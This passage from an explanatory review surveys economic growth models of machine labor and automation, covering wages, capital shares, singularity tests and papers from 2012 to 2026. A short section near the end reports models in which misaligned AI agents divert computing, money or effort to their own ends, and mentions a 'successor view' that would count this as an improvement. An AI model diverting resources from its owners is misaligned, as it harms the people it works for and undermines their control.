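| Productivity growth speeding up | Peaked in the 1950s; 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rising | Up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
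| Capital growing ever faster than output | Fell relative to output by 0.2% a year in 2000–2012 | Negative |
| Information's share of all capital rising | From 4.6% in 1960 to 10.1% in 2012 | Positive |
| Hidden gains appearing in industries that use computers | No general acceleration in 1987–2014 | Negative |

The last test addresses the common complaint that official statistics miss much of what Silicon Valley produces. If statisticians underestimated how good an airline's computers had become, the airline would seem to carry more passengers with the same equipment, and its measured productivity would jump. Nordhaus finds no widespread jumps of this kind.

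Nordhaus extends the trends in the two positive tests to see when they would matter. In his simulation, growth passes 20 percent a year, his threshold for a singularity, when capital's share of income reaches 80 percent. At the recent pace, this would happen around 2100, give or take twenty years. Information would need more than a century to reach 80 percent of all capital. He concludes that the singularity "is not near". In the journal version, he calls this conclusion tentative and offers the tests as a way to get early warning. The blog post *Professor Nordhaus* (2024) reprints the opening of that version.

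The tests would give more warning under some models than others. In Hanson's simplest model, the growth rate, capital's share of income and computers' share of the total value of capital stay constant until machine workers become worth building, so an economist applying the tests a year earlier would see nothing unusual.

If machines take over jobs one at a time, capital's share would change before an explosion, but extending the early trend in a straight line could badly misjudge the timing. In the earlier example of such an economy, machines go from 10 percent of jobs to 30 percent over forty years. That is half a percentage point a year, close to the pace Nordhaus found for capital's share. At that rate, machines would take another 120 years to reach 90 percent of jobs, but in the example they take five. The tests are good evidence that no explosion had begun by about 2014, but much weaker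 evidence about when one might begin.

Readers outside economics raised related doubts. One commenter in the forum thread *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?* thought the tests used a small amount of short-term data and relied on stronger assumptions about technology than Roodman's curve fitted to world history. The commenter still took the tests as evidence against a singularity soon and, on economic arguments alone, put the chance of one by 2100 at probably below half.

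Hanson responded generously in *Failed Singularity Model*. He wrote that Nordhaus's model was far from the only one possible but set "a good standard for future efforts", and he asked readers for a simple model that fit the data better, without proposing one himself.

### Robots that compete with workers

Wage data led other economists to models in which wages could fall. *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?* (Berg, Buffie and Zanna, 2018), an International Monetary Fund working paper, reports that most macroeconomic models had treated new technology as making an input more effective. In such models, inequality may grow, but pay eventually rises for every kind of worker. That was hard to reconcile with American data after 1980, when the wages of low-skilled workers fell for long periods. A few economists therefore began to model robots as a special kind of capital that adds to the supply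 of labor, as Hanson had done with L = H + U.

Jeffrey Sachs and Laurence Kotlikoff built an early model of this kind in 2012. As Berg and colleagues describe it, older skilled workers produce goods with the help of young unskilled workers and robots. If robots are close enough substitutes for the young, better robots reduce young workers' wages. Only the young save, and with lower wages they invest less in robots and in their own education. The next generation is then poorer and invests even less. People who are old when the robots improve gain, but everyone after them can lose.

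Sachs developed a variant in 2015 with Seth Benzell and Guillermo LaGarda. In it, firms can make goods with workers and ordinary capital or with robots alone, and owners can convert either kind of capital into the other immediately. When robots improve, owners convert ordinary capital into robots, which leaves workers with less equipment and lower pay. In a version with a second sector that robots cannot enter, the economy can either grow forever or shrink forever, and Berg and colleagues find that shrinking is much more likely.

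These models share Hanson's premise about robots but reach nearly the opposite conclusion about growth. Hanson assumes that investors supply as much capital as can earn the going rate of interest. If all investment instead comes from wages, machines that reduce wages also reduce the money available to build more machines. Berg and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that wages fund all investment in the United States, where most wage earners save little or nothing.

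In their own models, only capitalists and skilled workers save. Robots compete with people but complement ordinary capital, such as buildings and other machines. More robots therefore make buildings more profitable, so investors put up more of them, which raises the demand for both human and robot labor. In the invented economy at the start of the report, where 63 machine workers cut one person's pay from 267 units to 67, eight times as many tools would raise it to 133.

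Berg and colleagues tried four versions of their model, in which robots compete for all tasks, for some tasks, only with unskilled workers, or only in one sector. Income per person eventually rises by 30 to 240 percent. In the main version, real wages fall at first, and their recovery "can easily take generations". In Hanson's model, where output doubles every 18 months, a gain of 240 percent would take less than three years. The results differ mainly because Berg and colleagues study robots that improve once, whereas Hanson's get cheaper every year. Berg and colleagues also present a scenario of runaway growth for the version in which robots compete for all tasks.

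They also criticize Nordhaus for treating labor and all capital other than information technology as a single input. This led him to assume that computers replace that input only moderately well, and so to predict strongly rising wages. But in his own figures, real wage growth slowed from 2.0 percent a year in the 1990s to 1.1 percent from 2000 to 2013.

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo proposed a more hopeful model in 2016. In their model, machines are perfect substitutes for people in some tasks, but inventors keep creating complex new tasks that only people can do. If automation and the creation of new tasks advance at the same pace, wages rise in the long run. Nordhaus replies that superintelligent machines would automate the work of automating, and would take over tasks faster than anyone could invent new ones.

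| Model | How machines compete with people | Who pays for the machines | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson, 1998 | Perfect substitutes in every job | Investors, at a constant interest rate | Fall with the price of computers |
| Sachs and Kotlikoff, 2012 | Close substitutes for unskilled workers | Young unskilled workers | Unskilled pay falls, then falls further |
| Nordhaus, main model | Elasticity of 1.25 | A constant share of output | Rise ever faster |
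| Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2016 | Perfect substitutes in some tasks | All households | Rise in the long run |
| Berg and colleagues, main model | Close substitutes in all tasks | Capitalists | Fall, then recover slowly |

### Why it took so long

Economists had the mathematics to derive the result, if Fernald and Jones were right that it is easy to show, but the standard models gave them no reason to look for it. Nordhaus notes that these models assume steady growth in productivity and income, which is what rich countries had experienced. The equations produced unusual results only if a theorist assumed that factories could make workers.

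The lack of data is the best-supported explanation. Nordhaus writes that researchers who study growth empirically had not taken unlimited growth seriously, partly because productivity had not accelerated. They also disliked the assumption, needed in some models, that research never has diminishing returns. Interest in robots revived once there were facts for the theory to explain. Fernald and Jones pointed to the rise in capital's share of income in many countries since about 1980, and Berg and colleagues pointed to stagnant wages over the same period.

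The subject also seemed remote. Almost twenty years after Hanson wrote, Nordhaus warned economists that his section on artificial intelligence would probably resemble science fiction to them.

Publication in marginal venues probably mattered less than it might appear. Economists often cite unpublished papers. In a chapter on AI and growth, for example, Aghion, Jones and Jones refer readers to Nordhaus's 2015 draft for the economics of a singularity, and they cite Good, Kurzweil and the novelist Vernor Vinge for the idea itself. The author's standing may have mattered more than where the work was published. Nordhaus had found Hanson's paper but did not discuss it, so obscurity cannot be the whole explanation either.

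The change came between about 2012 and 2018. The Star Tribune's *Economists grapple with the future of the labor market* describes packed sessions on automation at an annual meeting of the American Economic Association near the end of that period. Many economists there still thought a surge in productivity was unlikely to put millions out of work soon, if ever.

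## Which assumptions later growth models kept, changed or dropped

Some later growth models assume, as Hanson's 2001 model did, that machines can eventually do all human work. Most of them build on other papers, but their equations have much in common with his. They differ from his model in how they treat natural resources and investors' returns, which changes the forecast for wages, and they leave out nearly everything that distinguished an emulation from a tool.

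| Early assumption | In later models | Effect of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Investors can build machine workers like any other capital | Kept | None; growth still stops depending on the number of people |
| Machines replace people within a job and complement them in other jobs | Kept, but jobs depend on each other more tightly | Wages rise for longer, then fall harder |
| Markets are competitive | Mostly kept | With a single employer, automation can lower output |
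| Fixed factors receive 23 percent of income | Changed to 10 percent, 5 percent or nothing | Much faster growth |
| The interest rate is constant in steady growth | Changed; returns can keep rising | Wages fall more slowly than machine prices, or rise |
| Machine workers agree to be copied, borrow and keep their wages | Dropped | Owners and customers get what the workers would have kept |
| Competition selects thrifty workers | Dropped | Slower growth |
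| A machine worker has needs that its pay must cover | Dropped | Upkeep becomes an ordinary cost of capital |
| Machines have human-level ability | Dropped | Machines can speed up research as well as production |

The last four assumptions come from Hanson's writing on emulations, and his growth model already worked without them.

### When a machine worker pays for itself

In their survey, revised in September 2025, Trammell and Korinek restate many of the models in a common notation. They follow Hanson in using a Cobb-Douglas formula for land. They also credit Hanson and a 2023 paper by Sasaki with the point that rising wages can make even expensive machine workers profitable, and they give an exact condition for when this happens.

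In their version, owners can use capital either as equipment or as machine workers:

output = A × equipment^α × (people + machine workers)^(1 − α)

Owners start making machine workers once

capital per person > price of a machine worker × α ÷ (1 − α)

If α is one-third, the right side is half the price of a machine worker. Suppose a machine worker costs $1 million, and each person works with $150,000 of equipment, a figure that grows by 2 percent a year. Equipment reaches $500,000 per person after about 60 years. By then wages are so high that a dollar spent on machine workers earns as much as a dollar spent on equipment, even though the machines are no cheaper. If their price halved every two years, this would happen in a little over three years.

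Trammell and Korinek conclude that full automation will probably happen eventually if it is possible at some price, however high, even if current economic data show no sign of it. This conclusion depends on wages continuing to grow until then, and it doesn't include a date.

Nearly all of these models assume competition between firms, as Hanson did. The exception is *Can an increase in productivity cause a decrease in production?* (Barkan, 2024), in which one firm is both the only seller and the only employer. Hiring more people forces it to raise everyone's pay, so it has an extra reason to prefer machines. Once automated production is good enough, the firm replaces its whole workforce. Its profit rises, but total output falls because the machines still produce less than the people did. Output recovers only if the machines keep improving. Barkan holds the amount of capital constant, so the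 model describes a sudden change better than a long period of growth.

### A much smaller fixed factor

Once machines can do all work, the income share of fixed factors determines how far growth exceeds the technical progress behind it:

growth of output = technical progress ÷ income share of fixed factors

Hanson's share of 23 percent multiplies technical progress by about 4.3. Trammell and Korinek use 5 percent, which multiplies progress by 20. Before automation, when the number of people also limits growth, the multiplier is about 2 with Hanson's numbers and 1.5 with theirs. Automation therefore about doubles the multiplier in his model and raises it about 13-fold in theirs.

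This explains much of the gap between Hanson's two forecasts. If we scale up his three powers to leave 5 percent for land, and computer prices keep halving every two years, output grows at a continuously compounded rate of about 250 percent a year. It doubles every 14 weeks instead of every 18 months, which is much closer to the weeks or months he inferred from economic history.

The smaller share is closer to what natural resources now earn, and Trammell and Korinek see no noticeable rise in the resource share. People use less than 1/5,000 as much energy as sunlight delivers to the Earth's surface over the same period, and the rare-earth metals used in electronics are widespread in the crust at low concentrations.

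But if the elasticity of substitution between resources and machines is below one, resources' share of income rises as machines multiply, and growth eventually stops. Estimates of the elasticity between energy and other inputs are often far below one over short periods and higher over long ones, because users need time to adapt. They would have very little time in an economy that doubles every fourteen weeks, so the short-run estimates may be the relevant ones.

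### Wages when machines get cheaper

After owners begin making machine workers, a dollar has to earn the same in either use. In Trammell and Korinek's model this means that

wage = return on capital × price of a machine worker

Hanson's formula is similar, but it adds the loss that owners suffer when newer machines undercut theirs. The later model has no such loss, because better technology improves every machine already in use, as a software update might.

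The bigger difference is in the return on capital. In Hanson's model, fixed factors bring it back to a constant level, because adding capital makes land relatively scarcer and reduces what further capital can earn. With a constant return, wages must fall as fast as machine prices. Without a fixed factor, the return rises as machines get cheaper and does not fall back. Labor has an exponent of two-thirds in the example above, so when machine labor becomes 3 percent cheaper, a dollar of capital produces about 2 percent more.

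The table gives continuous yearly rates of change, with general technology improving by 1 percent a year.

| | Price of a machine worker | Return on capital | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's model | −35% | constant | −35% |
| No fixed factor, same fall in price | −35% | +24% | −11% |
| No fixed factor, slower fall in price | −2% | +2.3% | +0.3% |

In the second row, a machine worker costs one thirty-second of its original price after ten years, but the return on capital has risen elevenfold, so the wage has fallen only to about a third of its original level. In Hanson's model, the wage would have fallen to one thirty-second, as the machine's price did. Without a fixed factor, wages rise whenever machine prices fall less than three times as fast as general technology improves.

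The return can't keep rising forever if land has any share. With a 5 percent share and the price decline in the second row, the return would rise for roughly two decades and then level off. After that, wages would again fall as fast as machine prices. By then, output in the model would be growing by several hundred percent a year, and construction delays or some other limit the model omits would probably have taken effect.

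When fixed factors have a smaller share, the forecast of falling wages also depends more on machines being perfect substitutes for people. Trammell and Korinek consider a case in which technology improves only capital, and machines and people are close but imperfect substitutes. Wages then rise as long as the elasticity of substitution is below one divided by the fixed factors' share. With a 5 percent share, wages fall only if the elasticity exceeds 20, and with Hanson's 23 percent, only if it exceeds about 4.3. In Hanson's own model the threshold is lower, at roughly 2.3, because only computers get cheaper and output grows little more than half as fast as the number of machine workers.

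### Tasks that depend on each other

Hanson's second model from 2001 placed every job on a line and let machines take over successive jobs along it. Later papers keep this structure, although they usually cite a 1998 paper by Joseph Zeira and work by Acemoglu and Restrepo as its source. The main change is that tasks depend on each other more tightly than in Hanson's Cobb-Douglas formula.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, rank tasks by how much computation a machine needs to perform them. They use AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean machines that can do every task people can. One unit of capital does the work of one person in each task that machines can already perform, and capital is useless in the rest.

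In this model, automation at first raises wages because capital spreads over more tasks and people concentrate on the few that still require human labor. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of one-half, automating half of the remaining human tasks can eventually quadruple the wage if the supply of capital grows enough.

The gain ends when capital is spread too thinly. People stop being scarce once

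share of tasks automated ≥ capital per person ÷ (1 + capital per person)

With ten units of capital per person, this happens when machines can do ten-elevenths of all tasks, or about 91 percent. Employers then use people and machines interchangeably in some tasks, so a person earns only what a unit of capital earns. The elasticity between tasks affects how far wages rise before this point, but not where the point is. The table works through one of Korinek and Suh's examples, with this amount of capital and an elasticity of 0.2.

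| Tasks machines can do | Output per person | Wage | Return per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | almost 0 |
| 80% | 7.3 | 6.6 | 0.07 |
| 87% | 10.4 | 4.4 | 0.59 |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Wages rise more than sixfold, peak at around 83 percent automation, and then lose about 85 percent of their value by the last row of the table. Someone who had seen only the rise would have had little reason to expect the fall. Even at the end of the fall, people still have tasks that no machine can do.

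More saving can delay or reverse the fall in wages, because extra capital makes people scarce again. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation and capital accumulation. With their parameter values, capital can grow by 18 percent a year in the long run. If machines take over 1 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, wages grow by 2 percent a year. Wage growth is fastest, at 18 percent a year, when machines take over 9 percent of the remaining tasks each year. Above that pace, faster automation slows wage growth, and above 18 percent a year wages collapse.

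This result assumes that some tasks always remain for people. In the two simulations where machines learn every task, wages collapse however much people save. If full automation takes five years, the collapse comes after about three. In another simulation, a burst of automation leaves a long tail of difficult tasks. Wages crash but start to recover around year nine, when there is enough capital again. Hanson's models have no such recovery unless some work stays with people, because investors there supply as much capital as can earn the going interest rate, so capital is never in short supply.

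Adding a factor in fixed supply, such as land, worsens the outlook for workers. When Korinek and Suh include a fixed factor that earns 10 percent of income, wages peak after about ten years and labor stops being scarce after 25. This happens even though machines take over only a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, so some tasks are always left. Growth eventually stops too, because automation is the only source of improvement in this version. In Hanson's model, technology keeps improving and computers keep getting cheaper, so land limits the growth rate but doesn't stop growth.

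The simulations are good evidence that wages can fall suddenly after a long rise, but not of what people would earn afterwards. With the parameter values used, the final wage is a little over a third of the starting wage. Trammell objects that this level has no particular justification, because different pairs of values fit today's economy equally well but imply very different wages once machines can do everything. Korinek accepted the point in discussion, and it reappears in the survey he wrote with Trammell.

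### Wages tied to the price of computing

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that a machine can do any job if it has enough computing power, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. The most a person can earn in the long run is the value of the computing that would replace them:

wage = computing needed to do the person's work × price of computing

Hanson's model implies almost the same rule, but computers in it keep getting cheaper relative to everything else, and wages fall with them. In Restrepo's model, the price of computing, measured in goods, settles at a constant level above zero, so wages stop rising but do not disappear. The price stays constant because all essential production eventually runs on computing, so doubling the supply of computing doubles output and each unit remains as valuable as before.

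Restrepo finds that total wages end up higher than before AGI. The argument is that a small group of workers could move to a zone without AGI, produce goods the old way and earn what they used to earn. If they stay in the new economy, their work there must be worth at least as much. Particular groups can still lose, because the result applies only to total wages.

The argument fails if the zone needs scarce resources besides people, as Restrepo acknowledges. Its farms would have to outbid data centers for land, and its workshops would need equipment that could earn more elsewhere. Restrepo adds that wages and the income from those resources would together still rise, but this does not help workers who own none of the resources.

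In Restrepo's model, some work, such as hospitality, crafts and live performance, might stay with people because growth does not depend on it. Pay for such work still can't exceed the cost of automating it. With Hanson's human-only jobs, by contrast, wages can rise along with output because customers won't accept a machine in those jobs at any price.

Labor's share of income approaches zero as computing expands, though the figures Restrepo cites suggest this could take a while. He puts the capacity of the world's computers at about 10^21 operations a second and that of a human brain at 10^16 to 10^18. Even at the lower figure, eight billion brains have 80,000 times the capacity of all those computers. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that the computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If the world's computing capacity grew at that pace, it would match that of all human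 brains in about 14 years using the lower figure, or about 19 using the higher one. If machines could then do every job as efficiently as a brain, people would earn at most half of all income, and their share would nearly halve with each further doubling.

The path to that point depends on whether computing or software is scarce. If the software exists but computing is expensive, firms automate each job only when it becomes worthwhile, and pay changes gradually. Hanson assumed this kind of transition. If computing is plentiful and the software arrives late, firms automate a job as soon as the software can do it, and the labor of the people who did that job suddenly stops being scarce.

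### Could wages fall below subsistence?

In January 2025, Barnett restated the Malthusian forecast in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. He estimated that the chance of human wages falling below what a person needs to live is about one in three within 20 years and two in three within a century.

Barnett argues that, in the short run, machine workers could multiply faster than the roads, railroads and factories they work with. The world's computing power often doubles within a few years, while doubling the American railroad network would be a huge project. Pay would then fall because workers would lack equipment, as it did in the hypothetical economy where 63 machine workers joined one person without any added tools. Barnett accepts that the machines might also build equipment and improve technology fast enough to prevent this, perhaps for many years.

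In the long run, he expects improvements in technology to run out. Even 1 percent annual growth in productivity would multiply it by about 10^129 in 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress stops, land and energy limit production, and pay falls toward the cost of a machine's energy. The calculation shows that progress must end at some point, but not that it will end within a century. His higher estimate holds only if machine researchers use up most of the possible improvements very quickly, or if the short-run argument is correct.

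Comparative advantage does not rule this out. Suppose a machine can do a year of a programmer's work for $2 and a year of an economist's work for $2,000. People would then have a comparative advantage in economics and would find jobs as economists, but nobody would pay them more than $2,000 a year.

A common reply is that people, unlike the horses that lost their work to engines, can use new machines, learn new trades, and own the technology that replaces them. People are also imperfect substitutes for machines. Labor economists usually find an elasticity of substitution of around two or less even between workers with and without a college degree, and if the elasticity between people and machines is that low, wages rise in most of the models above.

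That elasticity describes small changes in an economy where each group does some things better than the other. It may not hold when machines can do everything at a known cost. In a formula with a constant elasticity, the last few hours of human work become ever more valuable as machines multiply, and no machine can supply them. In Restrepo's model machines can do that work, so human pay has a ceiling. The reply is therefore convincing only if people will always do some things better or customers will always want some things from a person.

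Horses offer some support for the second possibility. Trammell and Korinek point out that total spending on horses has not approached zero, since people still pay for them out of affection and for sport. But that spending supports far fewer horses than there used to be, and the human population will not shrink to fit demand in the same way.

Trammell answered the general question in February 2025 with a table of cases, assuming that technology improves all uses of capital equally.

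| If all inputs double, output | Close but imperfect substitutes | Perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| less than doubles | Wages could go either way | Wages fall |
| doubles | Wages rise | Wages could go either way |
| more than doubles | Wages rise | Wages rise |

Barnett commented that the conditions for falling wages almost exactly matched his own. A reader wondered how both could be right, since one post made very low wages sound likely and the other made them sound as if they required an odd combination of conditions. Trammell replied that he was not taking a stand on the probabilities and, on balance, might be more pessimistic than Barnett.

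His reason is that wages can fall even without a fixed factor if owners move capital from equipment that helps people to machines that work alone, as in the 2015 model by Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda. If output depends on equipment raised to the power of one-third, doubling the machines' productivity cuts wages by 29 percent. In that case, wages rise only if technology that helps people improves more than half as fast as the machines.

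Barnett did not expect people to starve, since they could have other income. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, argue that full automation would probably make most people much better off even as wages collapsed. The three founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, so they have an interest in this conclusion. Their conclusion rests on the same economics as Hanson's forecast that humans would be rich, and like his, it depends on who owns the machines.

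### Models from 2026

Several models published in 2026 concentrate on partial automation, for which there are data. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) show that wages are highest when labor's share of income is at an intermediate level that depends only on capital per worker. They estimate that the share is above this level in the United States and eleven other industrialized countries, so further automation should lower the share but raise pay there. They attribute 16 percent of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling labor share. These countries still correspond to the upper rows of the table from Korinek and Suh's example, where automation and wages rise together. The estimate doesn't show how far away the wage peak would be if machines started learning tasks much faster.

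*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) reaches a compatible result in a model where AI is a separate kind of capital. If AI is a perfect substitute for labor, expanding it lowers wages. With the weaker substitution that the paper treats as realistic, wages rise but output rises faster, so labor's share falls. Output per worker increases in every case, so rising productivity does not rule out falling wages.

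Hanson compared steady paths and said little about workers between jobs. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) add job search in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*. In their model, which covers only 2026 to 2030, people whose cognitive work AI takes over have to look for jobs in other occupations. In the mildest of three scenarios, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth by 2030 and raises unemployment by about a tenth of a point. The model's results can be checked within a few years, so they are easier to test than Hanson's claims about the long run.

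### Workers with wishes of their own

In the 1994 essay, copying stopped when no capable emulation would accept lower pay. Hanson's growth model did not need this limit because it allowed for machines that either repay their debts or have an owner. Later models assume that the machines always have an owner.

This removes a small part of the wage. The copied lawyers in the earlier example cost $8,000 a year to run and earned $10,000, because none would agree to be copied for less. If a firm owned the copies and didn't need their consent, competition would push the price down to $8,000, which would make little difference to a human lawyer. There would then be 156,250 lawyers instead of 100,000, and the $200 million a year that the copies had kept would go to their clients as lower prices.

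Judging how well an economy is doing depends on whether its machines count as tools, whose use of resources is a cost, or as people, whose use of resources is consumption. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) returns to this question. In its model, AI agents whose goals differ from their owners' can divert computing and money to their own ends, and below a critical level of alignment each additional agent takes more than it contributes. The paper also notes that moving resources from people to agents could count as an improvement on a "successor view", which gives the agents' consumption full weight.

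Agents with their own aims also affect production. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models AI workers that may divert effort from useful work. In one of its cases, more automation makes useful work more rewarding for them, so they divert less and output rises, but wages could rise or fall. Hanson's emulations had a reason to work well because they needed the pay. A model that treats machines as obedient capital takes their effort for granted, so it can't describe what happens when they have no reason to work well.

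### Thrift, upkeep and ability

Hanson expected competition to favor lineages that reinvest nearly everything. Later models usually assume a typical household with fixed preferences instead, which makes growth slower than it might be. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, fully automated capital could grow by 40 percent a year if its owners consumed nothing, but households consume enough to hold growth to 18 percent. If a group with 1 percent of all wealth reinvested everything, it would own half of the economy after about 21 years, and the economy's growth rate would be climbing toward 40 percent. Automated investment funds could keep reinvesting everything, though human families might not.

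Selection works through copying and bankruptcy in Hanson's essay, but it can also work through training. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) describes how developers train language models to produce answers that people rate highly or that fit a set of written principles. These models can behave much like the consistent decision-makers of economics textbooks, though according to the chapter, training may also make them depart from what economic theory predicts. How patient or thrifty such agents are would then depend on what developers and buyers want.

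Later growth models treat subsistence as an ordinary capital cost. They count a machine's upkeep as wear or energy use, if they count it at all, so they no longer include workers who can't afford their own upkeep. They also tend to assume that people work the same hours at any wage, though people in Barkan's model choose how much to work. Assuming fixed hours hardly affects forecasts of output once machines do nearly everything, but it means that a model can show human wages far below the cost of food without any change in the human workforce.

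Dropping the assumption that machines can't exceed human ability matters little for production, since a machine that does twice the work is equivalent to two machines at half the price each. It matters more for research, where a larger or better mind may find things that many ordinary ones would miss. Trammell and Korinek calculate that automating research alone might raise long-run growth only from a third to half of the population growth rate, whereas automating production as well could make growth accelerate until resources ran short.
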